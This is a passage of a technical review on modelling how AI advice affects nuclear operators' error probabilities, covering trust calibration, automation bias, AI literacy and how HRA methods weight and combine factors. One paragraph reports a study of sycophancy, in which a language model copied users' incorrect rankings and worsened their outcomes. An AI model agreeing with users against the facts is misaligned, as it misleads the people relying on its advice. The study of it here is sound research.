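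*Four Types of LLM Reliance* offers a way to reconcile these findings by arguing that AI literacy changes how students rely on AI, not how much. On this view, students with more AI literacy would be more likely to use AI strategically or in a dialogue, and less likely to depend on it. If the same is true of operators, how often they consult an assistant would reveal little about their AI literacy.

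Teaching people about AI and observing what changes is a stronger test of the effect of AI literacy than comparing people whose literacy already differs, but the results so far seem to conflict. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Its references include a 2025 preprint titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both results could be right, because someone can use a model more thoughtfully and still believe its wrong answers.

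Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In their experiment, users' mistakes carried over into the model's answers, which made the advice worse and lowered the users' final performance. Training users in AI literacy and prompting made the model less likely to copy their incorrect rankings directly, but mistakes still carried over.

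Because the training improved the advice itself, literacy would affect both the assistant's accuracy, *a*, and the crew's response to the advice in the HRA event tree. A crew that types "we have a broken pipe, what next?" may get a worse answer than one that types "pressure and level are falling, what could cause this?" Measurements made with neutral questions would overstate the assistant's accuracy for a crew that has already settled on the wrong diagnosis. As the Nuclear AI Wiki's *Trust Calibration* page points out, operators find an assistant more trustworthy when it agrees with them, so its agreement would make the crew less likely to abandon that diagnosis.

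An experiment relating AI literacy to errors would have to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* does this by recording whether people follow or override the AI when its advice is correct and when it is incorrect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers only compare the accuracy of people with and without AI, which combines the two errors.

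A hypothetical example shows why the separate rates matter. Suppose a course on the assistant's failures cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30% but raises rejection of right advice from 2% to 4%. If the assistant is 95% accurate, 1,000 consultations produce 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. After the course, crews accept 15 wrong answers instead of 25 but reject 38 right ones instead of 19, so their total wrong responses rise from 44 to 53.

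None of these studies tested licensed operators. So far, AI literacy predicts attitudes and habits of use better than it predicts errors. This is too little evidence to justify a multiplier below 1 for a crew with high AI literacy.

### Trust calibration and why it is hard to score

The *Trust Calibration* page defines trust calibration as how closely an operator's trust in an AI system matches the system's reliability. A 2021 slide deck on the US National Academies website shows this as a graph of trust and reliability. People who trust a system more than its reliability justifies become complacent, while those who trust it less ignore it or turn it off.

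Trust here is an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation. It differs from reliance, which is a behavior. An operator who distrusts an assistant may still follow its advice when there is no time to check.

To place an operator on the graph, an analyst needs trust and accuracy in comparable units. Accuracy is a percentage, but researchers usually measure trust by how strongly operators agree with a series of statements. A trust score of 5 out of 7 doesn't show whether an operator trusts an assistant that is right 95% of the time too much. An analyst could instead ask operators how many of the assistant's next 100 diagnoses they expect to be right, and compare the answer with the measured accuracy.

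An operator's trust can match the assistant's overall accuracy and still be wrong for some types of event. Suppose the assistant is right on 99% of ordinary leaks and 55% of unusual ones, and one leak in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is about 95%. An operator who expects 95% for every leak trusts the assistant far too much on the unusual ones, which may matter most in the risk model. Accuracy therefore has to be measured, and compared with the operator's trust, separately for each type of event.

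Trust calibration can also change while the operator stays the same. If a software update cuts accuracy from 95% to 85%, an operator who still expects 95% trusts the assistant too much. The Nuclear AI Wiki would give SPAR-H one multiplier for AI reliability and another for trust calibration. Both multipliers would rise after the update, so the analysis would count the same loss of accuracy twice.

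A single scale from good to poor would also give the same multiplier to crews with different trust problems. Over-trust makes failure more likely after wrong advice and less likely after right advice, while under-trust does the opposite. The *Trust Calibration* page describes a third case, in which operators have seen so many generic, unhelpful answers that they stop reading them. These operators won't believe a wrong diagnosis, but they may miss a correct one.

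### How other conditions produce trust

In Cheng and colleagues' causal chain, automation affects trust, which in turn affects what people do. Many conditions may be involved. Of the 41 papers Yamani and colleagues found for their review, 21 dealt with the trustworthiness of the system, 9 with its performance, 6 with perceived risk and 5 with operator skill. They also describe a model that divides trust into a person's general disposition, the effects of the situation, and what the person has learned about the system.

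The review includes a formula for trust in a language model, proposed by Stanton and Jensen:

T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

Here u is the user, s the system's characteristics and a the context (not the accuracy *a* of the event tree). UTP is the user's general potential to trust, and PST is how trustworthy the system seems to that user in that context. Yamani and colleagues suggest calculating s by adding up six attributes, including safety, robustness and privacy. Unless the attributes have suitable weights, excellent privacy could make up for poor robustness, even though privacy would be of little help to a crew dealing with a ruptured tube. They leave both the weights and the function f to future research, so the formula cannot yet produce a number.

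The direction of some effects is uncertain. Yamani and colleagues reviewed some studies in which people relied more on automation when the risk was high, and others in which people used and trusted it less. They also note that nobody has yet studied how the risks of nuclear operations affect trust in language models.

If an analyst has already given values to accuracy, transparency and training, a separate value for trust would count part of their effect twice. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance* (2025), reviewed empirical studies and similarly found 24 factors that influence one another, often in non-linear ways. For HRA, it is simpler to leave trust out and measure its effect on the rates at which crews accept right and wrong advice.

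### Trust in a car that fails repeatedly

The best recent data on how trust changes come from a driving simulator. For *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 volunteers and analyzed the 50 with valid sessions. Each drove four times in a simulated car that steered and braked by itself. A few minutes into each drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and the driver was supposed to notice and take over. Two of the drives included a visual warning, and two took place in heavy traffic.

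Before and after the session, participants rated 12 statements about automated driving on a seven-point scale. On eight statements, trust fell by a moderate to large amount. Ratings of two others changed by a statistically significant but negligible amount, and the remaining two did not change significantly. The share of participants who said they would feel safe in an automated vehicle dropped from 74% to 28%.

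Participants also answered three questions after each drive. Their average score was 4.66 with warnings and 3.90 without, although the car made the same mistake in both cases. This supports the view that trust depends on the interface as well as on how well the automation works. But the score measures more than trust, because the questions also covered whether participants understood the system and agreed with its decisions.

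The fall in trust may have been an improvement, because the car failed on every drive and participants who trusted it less afterward were probably judging it more accurately. An HRA factor that treated low trust as a defect would penalize them for this. No group drove a car that worked properly, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the failures and how much from using the simulator.

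Correa-Jullian and colleagues conclude that risk models should include trust as a factor that changes with experience. Their experiment shows that trust can change considerably within a 90-minute session. They have not yet combined the trust ratings with reaction times and crashes, so the experiment does not show whether drivers with lower trust are more or less likely to crash.

### Confidence in information in the Phoenix method

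The factor closest to trust in the Phoenix method is "confidence in information", the team's belief that its information is accurate, valid and credible. Ekanem and Mosleh's *Phoenix* (2014) places it in a group called Bias, with morale, safety culture, familiarity with the situation and conflicting goals.

Ramos, Mosleh and Nishiono (2023), in *Phoenix HRA Methodology*, examined whether the method covers digital control rooms. Other researchers had suggested that HRA might need to add factors for over-reliance and under-reliance on automation. Ramos and colleagues answered that the method's Bias factor covers both, for instance through confidence in information, and that analysts could add questions about automation to be more specific.

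This works fairly well for AI advice, because a team can believe an assistant's diagnosis too much or too little, and Phoenix rates the team's belief rather than one person's. But Phoenix rates a factor by the probability that it is in a state that degrades performance. Too much confidence and too little can both degrade performance, so a single rating again doesn't show which is the problem.

Phoenix can distinguish these problems because it links each factor to specific failure modes. "Data discounted" would suit a crew that dismisses a correct diagnosis, and "plant/system state misdiagnosed" would suit one that believes a wrong diagnosis. Analysts could ask separate questions about too much and too little confidence and link each to its own failure mode, but Ramos and colleagues supply neither the questions nor the probabilities. Cheng and colleagues also warn that confidence in information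 may depend heavily on the automation's reliability and transparency, so this factor has the same double-counting problem as trust.

### Automation bias as a factor and as a failure mode

Stein defines automation bias as inappropriate reliance on automated output that reduces people's own search for information or their ability to detect errors. It can be a commission error, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, or an omission error, where someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them.

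Proposals differ on how to classify automation bias in an HRA. The Nuclear AI Wiki treats it as both a failure mode and a factor, and its summary of the HRA report lists an "automation bias PSF" as one of two factors that dominate the uncertainty. Stein calls it an "emergent risk factor". That wording causes no problem in Stein's paper, which is about how people review safety documents and includes no HEP calculations.

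This confusion inflates the calculated HEP. Suppose simulator tests show that when the advice is wrong, crews accept it without checking and then fail 30% of the time. The analyst enters 0.30 as the probability of the failure mode, then rates automation bias as "high" and applies a multiplier of 2. The probability becomes 0.60, although the 30% already included every case of automation bias in the tests. With the 95% accurate assistant from the earlier example, the overall HEP would rise from about 0.020 to about 0.035 without any new evidence.

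One test of a performance shaping factor is whether an analyst could rate it before seeing what the crew does. Workload and failure training pass this test. Automation bias mostly fails it, because the evidence for it is that people followed wrong advice. Calling it a factor would also be circular, because it would explain the crew's acceptance of a wrong diagnosis by the crew's tendency to accept wrong diagnoses. A plant can change its training or displays, but it cannot directly change a rating for automation bias.

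Bias can be a factor if the failure modes describe something else, as in Phoenix, where confidence in the information is the factor and a misdiagnosed plant state is the failure. Ekanem and Mosleh also define the failure modes as mutually exclusive to avoid counting one failure scenario twice.

Over-reliance can also lead to omission errors, in which the crew misses a fault because the assistant didn't mention it. Suppose the assistant correctly reports a ruptured tube but doesn't mention a relief valve that has stuck open, and the crew stops looking for other faults. This advice would count as right in the event tree, even though the crew over-relied on it. In IDHEAS-ECA, missing the valve is a failure of detection, so a single failure mode for automation bias under decisionmaking would not cover it.

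### The size of the effect and what changes it

Medicine has the most controlled research on automation bias. Stein describes a randomized study across 13 US states in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. If the biased AI represents wrong advice, these figures imply that an assistant has to be right 72% to 80% of the time to help. These thresholds are well below the break-even values for reactor crews in earlier examples, largely because clinicians gained more from good advice than a crew with an HEP of 0.01 could.

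In other clinical studies that Stein cites, people changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Doctors in training became less accurate at reading heart tracings, falling from 57% to 48%, when researchers deliberately gave them wrong computer interpretations. The studies measured these error rates in individuals working alone on written cases or test tracings, without a plant's procedures and alarms.

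Whether operators have seen the system fail is one of several conditions that affect automation bias and could serve as factors. Aviation research in Stein's review found that training with deliberate automation failures reduced the bias more than warnings did, but did not eliminate it. Ordinary use won't provide this experience if the assistant is very accurate. An operator who consulted a 99.9% accurate assistant 20 times a year would wait 50 years, on average, for a wrong answer. Trainers would therefore have to plant wrong answers in the simulator, but if they planted too many, operators might learn to reject good advice.

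In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally responsible for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but people who only had to follow a procedure did not. An analyst could cover accountability under SPAR-H's factor for work processes.

Having several people in the control room may help less than expected, since the same line of research found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. IDHEAS-ECA's lowest error probabilities are based on the assumption that crew members check one another's work. An analyst should not take that check for granted if everyone in the room has read the same answer from the assistant.

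## How a factor gets its number, and what data exist

An analyst can get a number for a factor by comparing error rates with and without it, by asking experts, or by borrowing the value of a similar factor. HRA methods mix all three, and a reader can't tell from the number alone which was used. A weight of 2, for example, may be based on thousands of counted errors or on a rule of thumb.

### Three routes to a multiplier

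The most direct way to get a factor's number is to count errors. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra catalog the error data behind IDHEAS-ECA for the NRC in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. In one set of records from simulator training, nuclear operators performed unsatisfactorily in 3 of 61 diagnoses (4.9%) when they had misleading information and in 25 of 2,552 (about 1%) when they did not. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a multiplier of about 5. Because the first rate is based on only three errors, the true multiplier could be from about 1.6 to 16. Other conditions may also have made those 61 diagnoses harder.

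Where nobody has counted errors, experts can estimate how often they occur. For an earlier method in the IDHEAS family, six experts from the NRC and the nuclear industry estimated how often a licensed crew would fail to consult an alternative source when its main source was wrong. They put the probability at 0.012 if the error was obvious and 0.32 if it was not, which implies a multiplier of about 27. A fluent wrong diagnosis would usually not be obviously wrong, so the higher probability would apply. But the panel assumed that operators follow procedures and diagnose correctly when they have the right information, and this assumption may not hold for a crew that asks an assistant first.

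Experts can also miss the effect of misleading information. In an international study that Xing and colleagues describe, ten crews faced a loss of feedwater with the level indicators of two steam generators stuck at 14% and 16%. The crews were supposed to start feed and bleed cooling when two levels fell below 12%, so the displayed levels never met the criterion. Seven of the ten crews failed to start it in time. Fourteen teams of HRA analysts had the scenario description and the procedures, but most did not identify the misleading indicators as a main cause of failure and predicted HEPs much lower than the observed failure rate. Analysts have far less experience with misleading AI assistants, so there is little reason to expect better predictions for them.

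The quickest way to get a number for a factor is to borrow one from an existing method. IDHEAS-ECA gives a weight of 14 to poor training in the failure modes of information sources. An analyst could apply that weight to operators who do not know how a language model fails, which would raise a base HEP of 0.01 to 0.14. This assumes that not knowing how a language model fails has the same effect as not knowing how a gauge fails. The analyst would also be applying a weight for detection to understanding.

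### From an experiment to a weight

Xing and colleagues sort published error rates into 27 tables. The first three cover base error probabilities, and the next 17 cover weights, with one table for each factor. The rest cover topics such as recovery and how long tasks take. For each entry, they identify the task and what counted as an error, choose the matching failure mode and attribute, and note any other conditions that could have affected the result.

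One entry comes from an experiment in which people carried out a sequence of steps on a computer from memory, alone and without a time limit. The experimenters interrupted them for different lengths of time and recorded how often they lost their place. The last column gives each rate divided by the rate without an interruption.

| Length of interruption | Lost their place | Weight |
|---|---|---|
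| none | 2% | 1 |
| 3 seconds | 4% | 2 |
| 13 seconds | 10% | 5 |
| 22 seconds | 14% | 7 |

People also sometimes chose the right step but carried it out incorrectly. The rate of these errors stayed at 2% however long the interruption lasted, so the weight for them is 1. An operator who pauses a procedure for 22 seconds to read an assistant's answer might therefore be more likely to skip a step afterward, but no more likely to turn the correct valve the wrong way.

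A weight transfers from one group of people to another more easily than an error rate does. The participants had no colleagues to check their work. If a colleague had caught four out of five errors in every condition, the error rates would have fallen from 2% and 14% to 0.4% and 2.8%, but the weight would still be 7.

Base probabilities are not protected in this way, so the NRC staff had to correct them. To estimate the lowest achievable error rate for detection, they divided a measured rate by 5 if either self-checking or checking by another person was missing, and by 10 if both were missing. When a task involved both understanding and decisionmaking, they usually assigned half of the error rate to each. They made these adjustments by hand in 2019 because they had too few data for a stable statistical fit. The same divisors would not suit an experiment on AI advice if the whole crew had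 read the same answer.

For some attributes, the staff had no error rates. They assigned a weight of 1.2 if studies showed harm to another measure of performance, and 1.1 if the evidence came only from ratings, observations or analyses of causes. Under these rules, poor explanations would probably get a weight of 1.1, because the closest nuclear evidence is the Halden crews' ratings of their own awareness. That would raise an HEP of 0.01 to 0.011. Such a small change does little harm, but readers who saw the 1.1 in a table of measured weights would assume it had been measured too.

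### Pilots with a faulty icing display

The catalog's closest match to AI advice comes from pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft under time pressure. Some had a display that reported the state of the icing, and this display was sometimes wrong. Xing and colleagues list how often the aircraft began to shake, which is a sign that it is about to stall:

| Display | Rate of shaking |
|---|---|
| accurate | 7.9% |
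| none | 20.6% |
| inaccurate | 73.6% |

The break-even formula for advice accuracy uses the failure rates after right advice (e₁ = 0.079), without advice (h = 0.206) and after wrong advice (e₂ = 0.736). These give a break-even accuracy of (0.736 − 0.206) / (0.736 − 0.079), or about 81%. In a set of entries with a more complex task, the rates of actual stalls were 18%, 30% and 89%, in the same order, which gives a break-even accuracy of 83%.

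Both calculations assume that the highest rate covers only the trials in which the display was wrong. The entries describe the information as "(30%) inaccurate", which could also mean the rate is an average over right and wrong displays. If so, e₂ would be higher still.

The 81% would not carry over to a reactor crew, because an unaided crew fails far less often than one time in five. The pilots' susceptibility to wrong information might carry over better. About two-thirds of those who would have coped without the display failed when it was wrong. If a crew with an unaided HEP of 0.01 responded the same way, e₂ would be about 0.67 instead of the 0.30 in the earlier invented example, and the break-even accuracy would rise from 98.3% to 99.2%.

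Another pair of entries concerns transparency. Pilots with an inaccurate display stalled in 64% of cases when they did not know about the inaccuracy, but in 36% when they had information about how the display's accuracy was changing. This suggests a multiplier of 1.8 for leaving that information out. Nothing in the draft catalog had been independently verified, and Xing and colleagues advise analysts to verify the data before using them.

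### Grading the evidence for the AI factors

A simple scale with five grades is enough to compare the AI factors:

- **Named only:** someone has proposed the factor but nobody has given it a number.
- **Judged:** the number is an estimate by experts or by an analyst.
- **Borrowed:** the number belongs to a similar factor in an existing method.
- **Measured outside the task:** experimenters counted errors, but with different people, systems or tasks.
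- **Measured in the task:** experimenters counted the errors of trained crews using a generative assistant on plant events, with and without the condition.

| Factor | Closest thing to a number | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accuracy | a language model's score on the reactor operator examination; pilots' failures with right and wrong displays | measured outside the task |
| Explanation quality | crews' ratings of their own awareness, but no error rates | named only |
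| Transparency | students' acceptance of right and wrong advice about uncrewed vehicles | measured outside the task |
| AI literacy | IDHEAS-ECA's training weight of 14, which applies only to detection | borrowed |
| Trust calibration | illustrative values in the Nuclear AI Wiki | judged |

A factor with a higher grade can still have an unsettled effect. Several experiments have measured the effect of transparency, but their results conflict on whether it helps people reject wrong advice. AI literacy has a single clear weight, but that weight is borrowed, and less is known about whether it applies.

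As of April 2026, the Nuclear AI Wiki called all values for AI factors illustrative because no empirical data existed to validate them. The newer work by Hwang and colleagues and by Bye does not change any of the grades.

### Takeover errors on an autonomous ferry

The closest example of the full process, from choosing factors to calculating error probabilities, comes from shipping. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) studied people supervising a simulated version of milliAmpere2, a small autonomous passenger ferry built to cross a canal in Trondheim, Norway.

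The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 regular video game players. Each participant watched the ferry cross back and forth by itself until it met two boats. It stopped to let the first one pass, which left it in the path of the second. The ferry could not handle this situation, so the participant had to notice the danger, switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick.

The researchers varied five factors, each with two levels:

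| Factor | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | navigator | gamer |
| Boredom | 5 minutes of monitoring before the danger | 30 minutes |
| Task complexity | one ferry, light traffic | three ferries, heavy traffic |
| Available time | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Warning | the system asks the operator to take over | no request |

They recorded how long participants took to take over and how far away the other boats were at that moment. They also measured the closest distance during manual steering, and asked in interviews whether participants had noticed the danger in advance and had a plan.

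Available time had the clearest effect on takeover time (p < 0.0001), followed by the warning (p = 0.007) and task complexity (p = 0.035). Boredom had no significant effect on takeover time (p = 0.16), though it did affect how close the other boats were when participants took over. Experience had no significant effect on any measure (p = 0.99 for takeover time).

Cheng and colleagues then built a Bayesian network. They drew a link from a factor to a measure wherever the effect was significant, which left experience out of the network. For each combination of linked factors, they divided the number of trials with a given result by the total number of trials. With 60 seconds available, nobody took over too late. With 20 seconds, the rates of late takeover were:

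| Task | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| one ferry, light traffic | 0% | 25% |
| three ferries, heavy traffic | 25% | 100% |

If every condition is equally likely, the network gives a 31% chance of failing to take over when the task is complex. The same rates imply a chance of about 6% when the task is simple. The ratio is 5, which happens to equal SPAR-H's multiplier for high complexity.

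The individual rates are too rough for a risk model. Only ten sessions in the whole experiment ended in a collision before takeover. A rate of 0% cannot serve as the denominator of a weight, and it does not show that failure is impossible. If it came from eight trials, the true rate could be as high as 31%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are uncertain because they had little data.

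Training may still be useful despite the result for experience. The navigators knew about ships and the gamers knew about screens and joysticks, so each group may have had an advantage that the other lacked. Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing experience into parts, such as knowledge of navigation and skill with the interface. In a control room, this would mean separating knowledge of the plant from AI literacy.

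The probabilities from the ferry experiment don't apply to AI advice, because the ferry acted rather than advised. But an experimenter could reuse the design by replacing the warning with a right or wrong diagnosis, varying the explanation and the crew's training, and counting how often crews take the wrong action. This would produce separate error probabilities for the two branches of the event tree.

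### A control room with an AI suggestion panel

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied something closer to advice. Their 47 participants, graduate students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. All had procedures on a screen. About half also had a panel that named the likely cause of a problem, often before the alarm, and listed a few steps with exact control settings. The panel combined a probabilistic model of the plant with a program trained by trial and error, and did not use a language model.

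Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first two, either the pressure control or the nitrogen supply of a methanol tank failed. In the third, a temperature control failure set off a flood of alarms and threatened the reactor. The researchers recorded reaction and recovery times, control actions, alarms and the final state of the plant. They also used smartwatches, eye tracking, and questionnaires on workload and awareness.

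The students with the panel reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but they scored lower on situation awareness. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. During the flood of alarms, the students with the panel became less accurate and reported more workload. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it had become hard for them to follow the suggestions precisely.

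The published accuracy score measures how far a participant's control settings were from those in the operating procedure. It can improve without any change in the number of failures, so an analyst cannot use it as an error rate in HRA. The record of consequences is more useful, because it shows whether each run ended safely or with air in the tank, a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor. The researchers have released their data, so an analyst could count the failures in each group.

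Those counts would give failure rates with good advice and without advice, but not with wrong advice, because the experimenters treated the panel's settings as optimal and did not plant mistakes in them. The lower awareness scores suggest that the students might not have noticed wrong settings, but nobody tested this.

The groups were also small. With about 24 people in each, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 10% and 45%, but would probably miss a much smaller difference. Using all three scenarios would add data, though three runs by one student provide less information than three runs by different students.

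Abbas and colleagues describe an older experiment that does report errors. In 2012, Hsieh and others tested an aid that helped 32 graduate students choose the right procedure for abnormal events at a nuclear plant. The aid reduced errors by 25%, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.75. This is a smaller reduction than SPAR-H allows for a good interface, which has a multiplier of 0.5.

### How many trials a multiplier needs

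Rare errors require large experiments. The usual formula for comparing two error rates, p₁ and p₂, with average p, gives the number of trials in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For rates of 1% and 2%, the numerator is about 0.232 and the denominator is 0.0001, so each group needs about 2,300 trials.

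| Question | Error rates | Trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does a condition have a weight of 1.2? | 1% and 1.2% | about 43,000 |
| Does right advice halve the HEP? | 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Does a condition double the HEP? | 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| Does a condition raise the HEP tenfold? | 1% and 10% | about 100 |
| Does a course reduce acceptance of wrong advice? | 50% and 30% | about 90 |

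A simulator that ran eight trials a day would need 575 days to show that a condition doubles an HEP of 1%, assuming that all trials are independent. If each crew did 20 trials and results within a crew had a correlation of 0.1, the study would need 2.9 times as many trials, or about 6,700 per group.

The harm from wrong advice is much easier to measure than the benefit of right advice, because error rates are higher when the advice is wrong. But an assistant that is 95% accurate would need about 1,800 consultations to produce 90 wrong answers, so experimenters would have to plant them.

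A practical program could therefore measure e₂ with planted errors and take the unaided HEP from an existing method. It could measure the benefit of right advice on harder events, where about 200 trials per group are enough to show a fall in HEP from 20% to 10%. For easy events, the analyst could assume no benefit, as IDHEAS-ECA does, until someone has run several thousand trials.

### Simulators, students and pooled records

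Difficult scenarios produce errors quickly. Xing and colleagues cite a simulator study in which five US crews made 65 errors in three demanding scenarios. The crews recovered from only 1 of 17 errors of understanding, compared with 2 of 5 errors of detection. Accepting a wrong diagnosis is an error of understanding, so an experiment on AI advice should run long enough to show whether crews later correct the error.

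Students are easier to recruit than licensed operators and can do more trials. They probably know too little about the plant to notice some wrong diagnoses, so the e₂ measured with them would be too high for a trained crew. Comparisons between conditions might transfer better to operators. If one explanation format halves students' acceptance of wrong advice, it may have a similar effect on operators, and a smaller test with licensed crews could check this. The comparison would mislead if the format worked by teaching students something operators already know.

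Pooling records from routine training would avoid the cost of a special experiment. By April 2019, the NRC's SACADA database, which collects operators' results from simulator training, had about 2,600 diagnoses classified by whether the information was misleading. Only 61 were in the misleading category, so even a large database may have few records of the condition being studied. If plants added an AI assistant to their training simulators, they could record its answer, whether it was right and what the crew did. To pool these records, they would have to agree on what counts as a failure, since Xing and colleagues warn that definitions differ between databases.

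### When an update changes the assistant

An error rate for reading a dial can stay useful for decades because dials and eyesight change little, but a supplier may replace a language model several times during a simulator study. The new version may be more accurate on average but make different mistakes, which affects *a*, or it may make the same mistakes with better arguments, which affects e₂.

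Engineers can remeasure *a* without a crew by testing the new version on the same set of plant events. Telling 95% accuracy from 98% takes about 590 independent cases per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same cases. Engineers need people to find out whether e₂ has changed. A reasonable compromise would be to show a few crews the new version's wrong answers and repeat the full experiment only if acceptance seems to have risen.

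A plant could also keep using one version of a model. The model that Hwang and colleagues tested runs on a single workstation, so its owner can decide when to update it. Measurements would then remain valid for longer, but the plant would be using an older model. The measurements could still go out of date if the plant changed the instructions, documents or sensor readings that the model receives, so a pooled record should include those details along with the version number.

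## What happens when the new factors are combined with the old

Even a well-measured factor can give a wrong HEP if an analyst combines it badly with a method's existing factors. Suppose an assistant reports a tube rupture without showing which readings it used, and an analyst rates the interface as poor for that reason. In SPAR-H, the multiplier of 10 for that rating raises the HEP for diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.1. If the method also had a transparency factor, with an invented multiplier of 5 for an opaque assistant, applying it as well would count the same opacity twice and raise the HEP to 0.5.

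### One weakness counted twice

With the same two weights, the sum that IDHEAS-ECA uses gives 0.01 × (1 + 9 + 4) = 0.14. The extra rating raises the HEP by 40% instead of fivefold. This error is much smaller, but the HEP should still be 0.1 because there is only one problem.

If the gauges were also hard to read, however, the analyst could legitimately rate the interface as poor because of the gauges and transparency as poor because of the assistant. Someone who reads only the ratings can't distinguish this case from double counting, so analysts need to write down the reason for each rating.

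SPAR-H's correction for extreme values offers little protection against double counting. A shorter paper with the same title as the manual, *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, presents the correction as a way to reduce double counting of influences that several factors share. But the correction applies only when at least three factors are negative, so it leaves the 0.5 unchanged. If the analyst adds a third negative factor, such as distrust of the assistant with an invented multiplier of 2, the corrected HEP is still about 0.50, so the third rating seems to have no effect.

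Clearer definitions would help more. Laumann and Rasmussen examined six of the SPAR-H factors, partly by interviewing consultants who had used the method in the petroleum industry, and concluded that new descriptions should overlap less. Anyone who adds a transparency factor should remove AI assistants from the definition of Ergonomics/HMI so that the two factors overlap less.

### Why one method multiplies and the other adds

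When there really are two problems, the choice between 0.5 and 0.14 matters. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), written for the NRC, reviews how established methods combine factors and reports interviews with eight developers and researchers. The interviewees generally had no strong mathematical reason for multiplying. They had followed THERP, and some liked that multiplication gives higher, more cautious results.

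SLIM, a 1980s method based on expert ratings, also multiplies in practice, although Baweja and colleagues treat it as an exception because it adds the weighted ratings together. SLIM then converts the total to an HEP through a logarithm, so each extra point on the total multiplies the HEP by a fixed amount.

The experimental evidence mostly supports adding the factors' weights rather than multiplying them. Xing and colleagues identified more than 200 papers that measured the effects of conditions both separately and together. Multiplying the weights tended to overestimate the combined effect, while adding them usually came close. When the individual weights were large, even the sum tended to be too high. Xing and colleagues also describe Liu and Liu's analysis of 31 papers, in which the median result from adding did not differ significantly from the median measured effect, while the median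 from multiplying was higher.

These experiments covered conditions such as heat, noise and lack of sleep, so they are only indirect evidence about AI explanations. The sum is still the better default for two separate problems.

The sum can also exceed 1. Baweja and colleagues took the three most severe weights for each failure mode in IDHEAS and combined them with 3,671 sets of base values. According to their table of results, the HEP exceeded 1 in 86% of cases for failures of understanding and in 80% for decisionmaking, the two failure modes that matter most for AI advice. The highest HEP was about 48. Their main text gives a range of about 1% to nearly 50%, which does not match the table. They recommend an S-shaped conversion that keeps the HEPs in the same order but below 1.

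All but one of the developers believed that factors influence one another. Baweja and colleagues suggest that adding suits independent factors and that multiplying may suit factors that interact. But multiplying also assumes a kind of independence, because opacity then makes failure five times as likely whatever the other conditions. With adding, opacity always raises the probability of failure by the same amount, 0.04 in this example, so neither rule allows a condition to matter in one situation and not in another.

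Adding and multiplying both greatly underestimate the error rate in one of Xing and colleagues' entries. Pilots read aircraft dials in different light and at different accelerations. In bright light, they misread 7% of dials at both 2G and 4G (two and four times the acceleration of gravity), so the higher acceleration has a weight of 1. In much dimmer light, they misread 20% at 2G and 45% at 4G, but both rules predict 20% at 4G. Xing and colleagues call a related pattern "gating", in which one condition has an effect only when another is severe enough.

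### Explanations that help at one accuracy and harm at another

Explanations could interact with accuracy even more strongly, because they could lower the HEP when the advice is right and raise it when the advice is wrong. In the earlier event-tree example, the crew's HEP was 0.005 after right advice (e₁) and 0.30 after wrong advice (e₂). Suppose good explanations help crews confirm right advice but also make wrong advice more convincing, so that e₁ falls to 0.0025 and e₂ rises to 0.45. These values are also invented.

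| Accuracy | HEP without explanations | HEP with explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0345 | 0.0473 | +37% |
| 95% | 0.0198 | 0.0249 | +26% |
| 99% | 0.0080 | 0.0070 | −12% |
| 99.9% | 0.0053 | 0.0029 | −44% |

The explanations lower the HEP by 0.0025 when the advice is right and raise it by 0.15 when it is wrong, which is 60 times as much. They therefore help overall only if the assistant is right more than 60 times for every time it is wrong, an accuracy above about 98.4%.

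A fixed multiplier for explanation quality can't be correct for assistants with both 95% and 99% accuracy. Tests with a 99% accurate assistant would give a multiplier of about 0.88. An analyst who applied it to a 95% accurate assistant would get an HEP of about 0.017 instead of 0.025, which is about 30% too low. This underestimate is dangerous because it would make the explanations appear to improve plant safety.

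The simplest remedy is a conditional multiplier, with separate values for right and wrong advice, as suggested earlier. In this example, values of 0.5 for right advice and 1.5 for wrong advice give the correct HEP at any accuracy. Similarly, Gideon and Boring (2024), in *Experience-Performance Impact Curve (EPIC)*, propose a curve to account for how operators' experience moderates the effects of other factors. A conditional multiplier can still produce an HEP above 1, since 1.5 × 0.7 is 1.05. Applying the multiplier to the odds of failure, as SPAR-H's correction does, avoids this.

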